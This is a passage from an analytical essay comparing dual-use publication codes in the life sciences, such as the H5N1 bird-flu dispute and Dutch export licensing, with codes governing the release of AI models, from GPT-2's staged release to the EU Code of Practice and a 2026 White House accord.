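| Wellcome Trust (grant proposals) | 2009 to early 2014 | Not given | 2 | Both refused on scientific merit |

Later figures for the microbiology journals are harder to interpret. The National Academies repeat a widely cited count of just over 16,000 manuscripts since screening began, of which the journals published four with minor modifications and did not publish two others. But the Society had received more than 22,000 manuscripts by July 2003, so that total cannot cover the whole period. Rappert reports that three papers out of 16,000 were sent for additional biosecurity review. In all of these sources, very few manuscripts were singled out.

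The Society rejected those two papers because their authors were unwilling to include full details of their methods, and it holds that other scientists must be able to repeat published work. Defrancesco, in *Bioterrorism papers under scrutiny*, reported that investigators had been asking the Society to let them withhold crucial details, and that its president, Ronald Atlas, wanted the National Academy of Sciences to convene publishers to discuss the problem. At least some authors wanted to be more cautious than the journals' rules allowed.

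The American Society for Microbiology said that it would not publish papers that violated its Code of Ethics, which in principle makes the code partly enforceable. But an author could not easily tell what would count as a violation. In 2003, a group of 32 editors, mostly from American journals, agreed to reject papers when "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits". Falkow (2003), in *“Statement on scientific publication and security” fails to provide necessary guidelines*, complained that the agreement gave scientists too little guidance.

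Most life-science journals had no written policy on dual-use manuscripts. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey by Resnik and colleagues of 400 randomly selected journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% (about 12) had such a policy. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use", and another apparently thought that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, written during the Covid-19 pandemic, says that only a minority of journals had written policies even then.

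Scientists were not much better informed than the editors. More than two-thirds of respondents to the 2007 survey did not know whether journals in their field assessed dual-use potential. About 1% had contacted an editor because a manuscript they were reviewing seemed to threaten national security, while 63% had reviewed manuscripts but had never done so.

### What low counts say about deterrence

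The screening figures fit several explanations equally well. Authors may have stopped submitting dangerous papers because they expected editors to reject them, which would be deterrence. It is also possible that hardly anyone was doing dangerous research, that scientists kept worrying results to themselves out of conscience, or that editors failed to recognise a problem.

The screeners picked out manuscripts by topic and did not count breaches, and a paper on anthrax may be harmless. The share selected at the microbiology journals rose from 2.2% in 2002 to 3.1% in early 2003, but this is no evidence that scientists were behaving worse. The US government was spending far more on biodefence after 2001, which would have produced more papers about select agents in any case.

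Even a real fall in dangerous submissions would be weak evidence of a fall in dangerous experiments, since an author who fears rejection can still do the work and publish only part of it. The Royal Society pointed out that publications are an incomplete measure of research, though it thought them a good measure of successful work.

Under the deterrence model, the screening probably deterred few people. Nature's publishers flagged 28 papers in four years and rejected none. This record doesn't prove that rejection was impossible, since even if each flagged paper had faced a 10% chance of rejection, all 28 would have got through about one time in 20. But an author who knew the record would have had little reason to think the chance was much higher than that. Her expected loss would also have been small because she could have sent a rejected paper to one of the many journals without a policy.

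A better test would compare journals that adopted a policy with similar journals that did not, before and after the change. If the policy deterred authors, the journals that adopted it should receive fewer worrying submissions, and some of the missing papers should turn up at the other journals. If it educated authors, more of them should declare in their cover letters that their work could be misused, or ask for advice before submitting.

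Rappert thinks the counts were low mainly because of how reviewers worked. They assessed one paper or proposal at a time, so somebody could nearly always argue that earlier work had already revealed the danger. The Royal Society made this argument about both standard examples, noting that researchers had published related work on poxviruses in 1982 and on poliovirus in 1981. Reviewers also tended to assume that research would bring benefits while demanding evidence of the risks, and nobody had given them a method for comparing the two. Scientists often had to flag their own projects, but they might be unaware of the problem or unwilling to report it.

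Scientists' accounts of their own work support him. In the 2007 survey, 38 people had modified a manuscript because of fears about bioterrorism, many more than the handful of modifications that the microbiology journals recorded. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, a more recent survey of American institutions, found that 89 of 209 respondents at public institutions said their workplace conducted research covered by the US policy on dual-use research of concern. Reviewers who find almost nothing worrying probably use a much higher threshold than the researchers themselves.

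### A toxin sequence withheld by its discoverers

In 2013 researchers described a new type of botulinum toxin for which there was no effective treatment. As Rappert recounts, they consulted several US government agencies and then published without the genetic sequence, which they planned to withhold until someone developed an antitoxin. The journal agreed to this arrangement.

These researchers clearly knew about the danger and knew they were expected to deal with it. Rappert mentions no penalty and describes the restriction as the researchers' own initiative. Advice from officials and an editor willing to relax the usual rules on openness seem to have been enough. The case shows that scientists sometimes hold back valuable results without being forced to, as supporters of unenforced codes expect. But Rappert does not connect the decision to a code, and people who ask the government for advice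 before publishing may not have needed one.

### The bird-flu experiments and the Dutch code

In 2011 a dispute began that finally drew scientists' attention to dual use. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each produced a form of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

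The Dutch case is the better test of a code because the Netherlands already had one, published by the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences in 2008. According to Oeschger and Jenal, this biosecurity code proposes that scientists consider, in some cases, changing how they communicate results to reduce the risk of misuse, and that they raise any suspicions of misuse.

It is unclear whether Fouchier had read the code or what he thought of it. According to slides on the case published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2021), the American debate about the project surprised the Dutch government. This suggests that nobody had used the code to tell the government about the experiment beforehand, although people at the university could have discussed it without ministers hearing. Publishing in full might not have breached the code anyway. The code asked scientists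 to consider changes, and an author could sincerely do that and decide that none were necessary.

#### Advice without a penalty

The next attempt to influence publication came from the United States, where NSABB reviewed both papers and recommended publishing them without certain details. The recommendation carried no penalty and was also difficult to implement. The board wanted people with a legitimate need to have access to the missing details, but according to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no authority was able and willing to decide who qualified. One group was in the Netherlands, and one of the journals was international.

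American rules made partial publication awkward too. Under a 1985 directive, the government either leaves fundamental research open or classifies it. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, editors therefore cannot redact a paper unless export controls apply, and they have almost always chosen to publish in full.

In late March 2012 NSABB reversed itself and supported publishing revised versions of both papers. It said new information had reduced its worries about immediate misuse and made the public health benefits look larger. The vote on one of the papers was 12 to 6. One member complained in a letter, later leaked, that the board had been looking for a way "to get us out of this difficult situation". If he was right, the members were reacting partly to the lack of any workable way to restrict the papers, and their change of mind is weaker evidence about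 the risks than it seems.

Meanwhile, 40 flu researchers had announced a moratorium on such work, which lasted a year. They understood the issue and held back voluntarily, which fits Lichtenberg's point about coordination. But they were also under intense public scrutiny and had good reason to fear regulation. The moratorium is therefore some evidence that a norm can hold without formal penalties, but only for a limited time and when the whole field is watching.

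#### What the export licence did

The Dutch government told Fouchier he needed an export licence to publish. The country had had a code of conduct for four years, but according to UNODA slides, the government saw the licence requirement as "the only instrument available". Scientists called the requirement censorship and a threat to academic freedom.

Fouchier initially said he would not comply with the export controls, and Scudellari reported in *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?* that he was prepared to publish without a permit. He then applied for the licence under protest, and the government granted it in April 2012. The Scientist's *H5N1 Researcher Continues Legal Battle* says that his paper appeared in *Science* that June, only after he had obtained the licence.

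Fouchier's compliance is probably the clearest sign of deterrence in the life-science record. He knew about the rule, openly disagreed with it and said he would break it, but in the end he complied. Learning of a danger can't explain the change, since he understood his own virus better than the officials did. Fear of the legal consequences is the most natural explanation, but his employer may have insisted, or he may have expected the government to say yes, which would have made applying easier than fighting the rule.

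The licence also had only a limited effect. It delayed the paper and gave the government a chance to stop it, but the government chose not to. Kawaoka's group needed no Dutch licence, and NSABB backed publishing its paper as well. An export licence could not have prevented the experiment either, because Fouchier had finished it before anyone in the government thought of requiring one. The binding rule came from outside the profession's codes, and nobody had designed it for this problem. The same was true of the rules on practising medicine, under which a court punished He Jiankui.

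Rappert suggests that governments could ask earlier which lines of research to fund at all. The US government moved some way in that direction when it issued a policy on dual-use research in March 2012, and by early 2013 it had a framework for deciding whether to fund particular H5N1 projects. A refusal at that stage can prevent an experiment, at least for scientists who depend on public money.

#### The court case and its aftermath

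Erasmus Medical Center had received its licence but went to court over whether it should have needed one. In September 2013 judges in Haarlem sided with the government. According to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013), they held that publishing without a permit would have broken European law on the distribution of biological weapons. Fouchier said he was "stunned". CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* noted that similar Dutch studies would also need permits in future.

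That threat lasted only until 2015, when an appeal court annulled the ruling on procedural grounds (Arms Control Law, *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, 2015). The court held that the centre had no case to bring because it had already obtained its licence, so the lower court should not have ruled. The judges therefore did not decide whether a virologist needs a licence to publish a paper. A scientist who doubts that the rule applies to her has less reason to fear a penalty.

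To reduce the uncertainty, the Dutch academy proposed a biosecurity advisory committee that could tell scientists early on whether they would need a permit. Erasmus Magazine's *No advisory committee for ‘dangerous’ research* reports that the government took two years to reply and then decided that a separate committee was unnecessary because researchers could turn to an existing biosecurity desk.

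That desk, the Biosecurity Office at the national public health institute, now offers the academy's code on its website together with a "quickscan", an online tool for spotting dual-use aspects of a project, and a video explaining dual use and export control, according to guidance from VU Amsterdam. A researcher who runs the quickscan before starting an experiment could still change the design, whereas neither the export licence nor the journal's reviewers could make Fouchier change his. The office could find out whether researchers do this by asking users some months later what they had changed.

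## Codes for publishing and releasing AI research: what they require and whether they are followed

Fouchier had finished his experiment before the Dutch government stepped in, so the only decision left was what he could publish. AI researchers began arguing about publication in February 2019, when OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced a text-generating model called GPT-2. OpenAI declined to release the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news articles. No government had required this, and AI researchers had no agreed code on releasing models. Conferences, scientists, governments and companies have since written several.

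### What an AI developer can release

Life scientists mostly publish methods and results, but an AI developer may also have a working model, which it can release in parts. The paper describes how the model works, while the code and training data help others build something similar. The weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model. The developer can instead keep the weights and let people use the model over the internet, which allows it to watch for misuse and close accounts.

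A project's ideas, code and model weights are useful to different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication makes the most difference to people who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. A new idea mainly helps skilled researchers who were already close to it. Code helps less skilled people, since an expert can reconstruct it from the paper, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. A developer worried about small-time fraudsters could therefore publish the paper and withhold the weights, though this would hardly hinder a government with its own AI researchers.

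Developers can also slow a release. The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, suggests releasing weaker versions first to see how people use them, announcing a release date in advance, or waiting until another group is about to publish something similar. A developer could also share the model only with researchers it trusts. The consortium concedes that in many cases these measures will not keep harmful users out permanently. The aim is to make misuse less convenient and give other people time to prepare.

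### GPT-2 and the comparison with computer security

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. According to Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, it released a smaller version of the model with the first paper and the full version eight months later. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is a term from computer security, where someone who discovers a flaw in a program usually warns the company that makes it, and tells the public once the company has had time to fix it.

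OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they were, but argued that this was a reason for openness, since researchers need access to a tool to guard against its misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious person could do the same, so withholding it was futile.

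The comparison with software flaws fails because most misuse of a text generator cannot be fixed in the same way. A company can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a case in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and very hard to give up. The Partnership on AI adds that it is unclear whom a researcher should warn about a method for making realistic fake videos.

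OpenAI knew about a risk and held back for a time without facing a penalty, much as the discoverers of the new botulinum toxin did. But the students' replication shows how little one group's restraint can achieve if others do not share it. Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A shared code is one way to state that decision, but the students disagreed with the decision itself and might well have ignored the code.

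### The main codes and who checks them

| Code | Who checks | What can follow a breach | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI recommendations, 2021 | Nobody | Nothing formal | Educational |
| NeurIPS checklist and code of ethics | Reviewers, with separate ethics reviewers for some papers | Rejection of the paper | Enforceable |
| G7 code for AI developers, 2023 | Companies report on themselves | Bad publicity | Educational |
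| Protein designers' commitments, 2024 | Nobody | Nothing formal | Mostly aspirational |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | The European Commission's AI Office | A fine, if the company has also broken the law behind the code | Enforceable through the law |
| White House accord, 2026 | Company staff, and auditors whom the company chooses | No penalty in the text | Between educational and enforceable |

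The accord does not fit Rappert's three types very well, because it has a procedure for finding breaches but no penalty for them. The table also does not show that the codes cover different things. The NeurIPS code covers papers, the protein designers' code covers their own research, and the G7, EU and White House texts cover companies that put powerful models on the market.

### Guidance for researchers and their managers

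Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) contains six recommendations: two for individual researchers, two for research leaders, and two for conferences and journals.

The paper recommends that researchers discuss the possible consequences of their work in every article they publish and encourage colleagues to do the same. It also asks them to report how much computing power they used, which indicates how expensive it would be for someone else to train a similar model. It asks them to focus the discussion on what their own contribution makes newly possible, because everyone who improves facial recognition could write the same paragraph about surveillance. For a small improvement, a sentence citing an earlier discussion may be enough.

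Research leaders should consider a project's consequences while it is still an idea, and commend people who point out risks. Commending them helps because a researcher who draws attention to the dangers of her own work may lose funding, or have her paper held up while a rival publishes first.

Partnership on AI advises conferences and journals to have ordinary reviewers judge only whether authors have thought seriously about consequences. A separate panel with a wider range of expertise would decide whether a paper is too dangerous to publish in full, and could ask for cuts, a staged release or restricted access to the code. The panel should not rely only on the risks that authors describe, because authors who expect rejection for admitting a risk will be tempted to hide it. The Danish biosecurity centre had a similar worry, that laboratories might hide the loss of a vial if they feared the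 consequences of reporting it.

This is an educational code, since nobody checks whether anyone follows it, and its authors call it a basis for further discussion. They say AI researchers do not agree on which research is risky, and suggest sorting projects into levels like the biosafety levels that biologists use. They considered recommending an AI equivalent of NSABB, but noted that NSABB covers only one country and had reversed its position on the bird-flu papers.

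### Papers that a conference can reject

NeurIPS is one of the largest AI conferences, and its acceptance decisions affect who gets jobs and grants. In 2020 it began requiring authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact. It also sent some papers to ethics advisers and, according to Zhang and colleagues, rejected four on ethical grounds.

The conference received more than 9,000 submissions that year, so it rejected fewer than one in 2,000 for this reason. That figure is as hard to interpret as the microbiology journals' low counts, but NeurIPS, unlike Nature's publishers, gave authors some reason to think their papers could be rejected.

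In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist covering reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. It has since made the checklist compulsory and rejects papers without review if they omit it. Authors may answer "no" if they justify it. The conference later added a code of ethics, under which authors releasing a model with a high risk of misuse should provide safeguards, such as making users agree to conditions before getting access. Reviewers can refer papers that worry them to ethics reviewers.

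The firmest penalty is therefore for leaving out the checklist. Organisers can see at once whether it is there, and Nagin's research supports this kind of near-certain detection as a deterrent. They will find it much harder to tell whether an author has thought about misuse or merely typed something plausible. Partnership on AI feared that badly designed requirements would become box-ticking exercises and make researchers resentful. Some of the researchers it consulted felt responsible for the effects of their work but ill-equipped to address them.

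Rejection also does not keep a paper from the public. Its authors can post the paper and code online the same day, as AI researchers often do before peer review. Rejected authors lose only the prestige of publishing at NeurIPS, though that matters a great deal to a doctoral student.

Researchers sometimes punish each other without invoking a code of conduct. In June 2020, a large group published an open letter against a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. A university press release had said that Springer would publish it, but Springer replied that the paper had only been under consideration for a conference, which had rejected it. The letter may not have caused the rejection, but anyone planning a similar paper could see how colleagues would react.

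### Promises by companies and protein designers

In October 2023, the G7 governments published a voluntary 11-part code for developers of the most advanced AI systems. Under the code, a company should test a model and reduce the risks it finds before release. Afterwards, the company should watch for misuse, publish what the model can and cannot do, and protect the weights from theft.

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire in which companies describe how they apply the code. The answers are public, so a journalist or a rival can compare them with what a company has done. But each company writes its own account, and the code has no penalty for a poor one, so the questionnaire gives companies little reason to stop doing something profitable. Newer companies may still learn from the answers what established developers do before a release.

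In March 2024, scientists who use AI to design proteins published their own commitments, which resemble the life-science codes more closely than any other AI code does. Individual researchers sign them. Some commitments, such as conducting research for the benefit of society, are as broad as anything in the American Society for Microbiology's 1985 code. Signatories also make a much more specific commitment to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

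A person who designs a toxin on a computer usually still needs DNA to make it, so a supplier that screens orders can stop someone who has never signed a commitment. The researchers who sign are presumably the least likely to order a toxin. Their promise to buy only from suppliers that screen could still matter if enough laboratories keep it that other suppliers lose business. A university could easily check whether its researchers keep the promise by comparing its invoices with a list of suppliers that screen, but the commitments do not assign anyone to do this.

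### The EU code and the fines behind it

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the only one of these texts backed by large fines. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most powerful models. Before putting such a model on the market, they must assess whether it could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a weapon, and report the results to the AI Office. They must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and report serious incidents after release.

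Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses to sign must show this another way. In 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaches these duties up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose the fine for breaking the Act, not the code, but it must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets the amount.

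If the fines deter anyone, it will be mostly because of the Act. The code supplies the detail, as the Danish centre's requirements do for laboratories. The fines are too new for there to be much evidence of their effect. If companies were already careful in 2025, when the Commission could not yet fine them, the fact that they are careful in 2027 will not be good evidence that the fines deter misuse.

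The EU AI Act does not apply to models developed solely for scientific research, so it places little constraint on a university group with a worrying paper. NeurIPS has more influence than the European Commission over such a group, but less over a company about to launch a product.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on the safety of the most advanced models. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the text. Each company promises four things:

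1. It will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not break into other people's computer systems.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

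None of the four promises covers when a company should delay or withhold a model, which was the original question about GPT-2. A company could keep all four and still release the weights of a model its auditor considered dangerous, as long as its controls were "operating as intended".

National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force and no penalties, and that no federal agency supervises it. The accord also doesn't specify what an auditor must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government will not appoint a common auditor, so each company can choose its own. An auditor who wants to be rehired has some reason to be lenient, though approving controls that soon failed would also damage the auditor's reputation.

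The accord's supporters think the government could enforce it anyway. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* mentions the argument that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could punish companies that break their public promises.

That argument is stronger for some of the promises than for others. A company that never hired an auditor would plainly have broken its promise, but proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder. A company might also doubt that the government wants to bring such cases. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the president described the approach as "self-policing".

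The Cato Institute also suggests that the audits would help courts distinguish a reckless company from an unlucky one. This resembles the argument that a professional guideline can become the legal standard of care, and it is more plausible for AI companies than for microbiologists. A judge could ask whether a company did what it had promised in writing and what its competitors were doing.

The companies made their promises more precise in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have their board committees meet by then. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but it will be harder for them to learn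 what the auditor found because the reports go to the company's own board.

### Have companies kept earlier promises?

AI companies had already made promises to the White House before the accord. Under President Biden, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024, including commitments to test models before release and to protect their weights. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping its commitments.

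The 16 companies scored 53% on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on this measure, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50%.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company might guard its weights carefully and publish nothing about it, since describing its defences in detail would help a thief. The low score for security therefore doesn't necessarily mean that security is poor. A low score for publishing a model's limitations would be harder to excuse, because companies promised to publish them.

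The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything because, as with the business codes, the companies chose whether to sign. But an average of 53% suggests that a public promise to the White House is not enough to make a company do what it said, or at least to make it show that it has.

### What AI researchers think about review before publication

A voluntary code needs the support of the people it covers. In September and October 2019, when the argument about GPT-2 was still recent, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading AI conference. Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

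Of these researchers, 59% agreed that institutions should review work before publication if it has some chance of causing harm, although only 20% agreed strongly. The question defined review as a serious and informed discussion of the ethics of publishing. The researchers were not asked whether reviewers should be able to stop a paper, and some who are happy to discuss their work may object strongly to a veto. The result is therefore better evidence of support for an educational code than for an enforceable one.

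While 84% of the researchers thought that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. OpenAI's decision to publish a paper but hold back the full model was therefore compatible with most of their views, even though it caused an uproar.

Respondents who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support review. Learning about the risks may make researchers more cautious, but it could equally be that cautious researchers choose to learn about them. Respondents had published less influential work on average than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities. The survey is also seven years old, and a new one should ask about a veto and about releasing model weights, which can't be taken back once released.

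Some answers suggest that staff could enforce a norm against their own employer. In the survey, 31% of the researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Saying this is easier than doing it, but employees have put similar pressure on a company before. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew the contract. A company that depends on a few highly skilled people may worry more about losing them than about a professional society. However, employees who object to weapons may not object to releasing a model too early, particularly if they own shares in the company.

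### Do the lessons from biology apply to AI?

Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that a norm from one field will suit another. Their example is a computer security researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. In computer security, publishing a flaw often leads to a quick repair, but fixing this one completely meant replacing the locking system in every affected building. Locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

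However, they mainly warn about borrowing from computer security, and they use biology to show why. Publishing a method for making a virus helps defenders much less if nobody can develop a vaccine. They tentatively argue that AI research often has the same problem, because its misuse exploits habits and institutions that are hard to change. Software that detects AI-written text is only a partial defence. The creators of Grover, a model that generates fake news, found that articles that got past their detector were then harder to catch unless they retrained it on many new examples.

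So their argument supports borrowing some of biology's caution, even though it is also a warning against borrowing. It does not apply equally to all AI research. If a model is dangerous because it finds flaws in software, the comparison with computer security is a good one, since the developer can give software companies early access to fix those flaws before anyone else can use the model.

A different objection is that AI researchers do not belong to a profession in the way that doctors do. Doctors broadly agree that they should serve their patients, and a licensing body can stop them from practising. AI researchers need no licence to train a model, and they have not agreed on what they owe the public, which makes it hard to write a code for them. Partnership on AI found that some researchers considered the consequences of their work not their responsibility, while others felt responsible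 but disagreed about what to do.

AI's lack of a strong profession is a good reason not to expect a code modelled on medicine's to work there, but a much weaker reason to treat AI differently from biology. Most biologists, like AI researchers, do not need a licence to practise, and many have given misuse little thought. If the lack of a strong profession makes codes ineffective in AI, it should do so in biology too.

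More importantly, Denmark's system works because a controlled pathogen is a physical material that has to come from somewhere, and the company that sells it must report the sale. Model weights, by contrast, are a file. Once a developer has published them, people can make any number of copies, and no inspector could inventory them all. A code for AI therefore has to influence the developer before release, whereas a biosecurity authority may have further chances to intervene after a paper is published, when someone tries to buy the materials.

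Before release, though, AI is in some ways easier to control than biology. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, so an accord with six signatories can cover much of the work that worries governments. An agreement among six laboratories would not cover a similar share of virology. A company that keeps its model's weights private can also enforce rules on its users by refusing dangerous requests and closing the accounts of people who persist. Fouchier could not control who used his methods once *Science* had published them.

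But the people who control these release points often have a stake in the decision. An editor who rejects a paper loses very little, while a company that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor. The Partnership on AI describes a case in which one organisation delays its release to reduce the risks, and a rival uses the delay to launch a similar system without reducing them. It also imagines a company that keeps its research secret to protect its intellectual property but claims the secrecy is for safety. An outsider would find it very hard to tell that company from a responsible one, because both would publish the same thing.

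## How long the codes are and who writes them

Scientists and AI companies often help write the codes that govern what they may publish or release. They know the subject better than most outsiders, but they also have more to lose from a strict rule. The six codes with a word count below range from under 200 words to nearly 1,000.

### Nine codes compared

Four of the life-science texts come from different kinds of author. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Biosecurity Codes* reprints a code proposed in 2005 by two academics, Margaret Somerville of McGill University's centre for medicine, ethics and law, and Ronald Atlas, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Statement on Biosecurity* (2005) contains five principles from a network of national science academies, then called the InterAcademy Panel. Rappert reproduces the Australian microbiologists'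 code, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Developing Ethical Standards for Life Science Researchers* (2023) sets out the Tianjin Guidelines.

The word counts cover the numbered or bulleted items and their own headings, but not preambles, section headings or lead-in phrases. A hyphenated word counts as one, and totals are rounded to the nearest ten. A dash means there is no count.

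| Code | Date | Items | Words | Written or issued by | Addressed to | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Society for Microbiology | By 2004 | 12 | 170 | Professional society | Its members | None in the text |
| Somerville and Atlas | 2005 | 9 | 320 | Two academics | Everyone in the life sciences, including institutions | None |
| InterAcademy Panel | 2005 | 5 | 200 | National science academies | Scientists who want to write a code | None |
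| NSABB considerations | 2007 | 34 | 810 | Government advisory board | Researchers, managers, reviewers and mentors | None |
| Tianjin Guidelines | 2021 | 10 | 580 | Two university centres and a network of academies | Scientists, institutions and governments | None |
| Partnership on AI | 2021 | 6 | – | Consortium staff, after consulting researchers | Researchers, research leaders, conferences and journals | None |
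| NeurIPS code of ethics | After 2021 | 22 | 960 | Conference committee | Authors, reviewers and organisers | Rejection of the paper |
| G7 code | 2023 | 11 | – | G7 governments | Developers of the most advanced AI | None |
| EU Code of Practice | 2025 | 3 chapters | – | European Union | Developers of general-purpose AI | Fines under the AI Act |

A code with more items is not necessarily longer. The Australian microbiologists' 12 items take fewer words than the academies' five, and the average item in the Tianjin Guidelines is more than twice as long as the average NSABB item.

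Of the six codes with a word count, the NeurIPS code is the longest and the only one with a penalty. Much of it covers matters such as consent, pay and copyright, and only one sentence of 39 words, about 4% of the total, is about releasing models with a high risk of misuse. Similarly, only 15 words of the Australian code concern biological weapons.

### Detailed codes and general codes

NSABB's focus groups had mixed views on how detailed a code should be. A detailed code can give concrete guidance, but it fails to cover new circumstances. A general code draws attention to the main concerns and leaves room for interpretation, but it often does not tell people what to do.

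A virologist who has made a flu virus more transmissible, as Fouchier did, may want to know whether she can publish her methods. The Australian code and the academies' five principles have no item on what to withhold. Under the Tianjin Guidelines, she should "strike a balance" between maximizing benefits and minimizing harm, which almost anyone can claim to have done. NSABB's considerations are more helpful because they include options such as delaying publication or sharing the methods with fewer people.

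Somerville and Atlas's code is the strictest. If there are reasonable grounds to believe that terrorists could readily misuse information, a scientist must seek to restrict it to "those who need to know". But somebody has to decide who needs to know, and when NSABB recommended a similar restriction for the bird-flu papers, nobody was both able and willing to do so. A more specific duty can therefore be harder to carry out if it depends on an institution that does not exist.

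Detail can also limit where people can use a code. NSABB's considerations refer to American review committees and to federal and state guidelines, so a scientific society in another country would have to rewrite those parts. The Tianjin Guidelines avoid this problem by leaving the details to each country and institution.

A longer code is not always more detailed. Of the 29 duties that NSABB lists by phase of research, five begin with "considering" and three more ask people to be mindful, attentive or aware. A university would struggle to show that a scientist had not considered something. It could more easily check whether she had fulfilled another of the duties, alerting officials to a dual-use problem, but only if there was some sign that she had noticed the problem.

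One solution is to write a short general text and put the detail elsewhere. NSABB's five core responsibilities are only 73 words long, and a society could adopt those and use the longer lists for training. Some of the Swiss scientists whom Oeschger and Jenal consulted similarly suggested a one-sentence commitment, comparable to doctors' Hippocratic Oath. Participants conceded that individual institutions were more likely to be able to write specific rules.

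Another solution is to revise the code often. NeurIPS first required statements about broader impact in 2020, without public guidelines on what counted as an ethical problem. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) reports that people asked for more structure and transparency, and that the conference published guidelines the next year. It later adopted the full code, which Bengio, Luccioni and Raji described as an initial version in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*. A conference that meets every year can revise its code fairly easily, but BWC members would find it much harder because they need a consensus.

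There is hardly any evidence on whether a code's length affects conduct. The closest is McNamara and colleagues' small experiment with the ACM's code, which suggests that detail adds little when people read the code only once. The experiment did not test whether people return to a detailed code when they face a difficult decision.

### A ban that both sides could cite

Under Item 12 of the Australian code, members must not "engage knowingly in research for the production or promotion of biological warfare agents". Rappert tests this seemingly clear rule on the three secret American biodefence projects, including the plan to make a more potent strain of anthrax.

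A critic of the anthrax plan could say that the scientists would knowingly be producing a warfare agent, whatever their reasons. A defender could reply that the purpose of the research is to test vaccines and that the agent is only a means to that end. The defender could also cite items 9 and 11, on new developments and microbiological hazards.

The two simplest readings of item 12 both have problems. If it covers all biodefence research, microbiologists could not help protect their own country's population, a restriction Rappert thinks would be difficult to justify. That reading would also conflict with items 9 and 11. If it covers only research intended for an attack, it forbids only work that scientists are unlikely to admit to. A sensible reading would draw the line somewhere in between, but the code includes no guidance on where.

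The word "research" in item 12 is a smaller problem. The BWC bans development and production but does not mention research, so item 12 goes further than the treaty by covering research, but it leaves out development. Rappert would have preferred the broader word "work", which would also cover development. That change would not settle the argument about anthrax, because both sides agree that the scientists would be working on it.

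#### Would a more detailed ban have settled the dispute?

In November 2002, nine non-governmental organisations agreed on draft recommendations for a code of conduct for biodefence programmes. Rappert quotes the draft, which is far more specific than item 12, so it is interesting to apply it to the same three projects:

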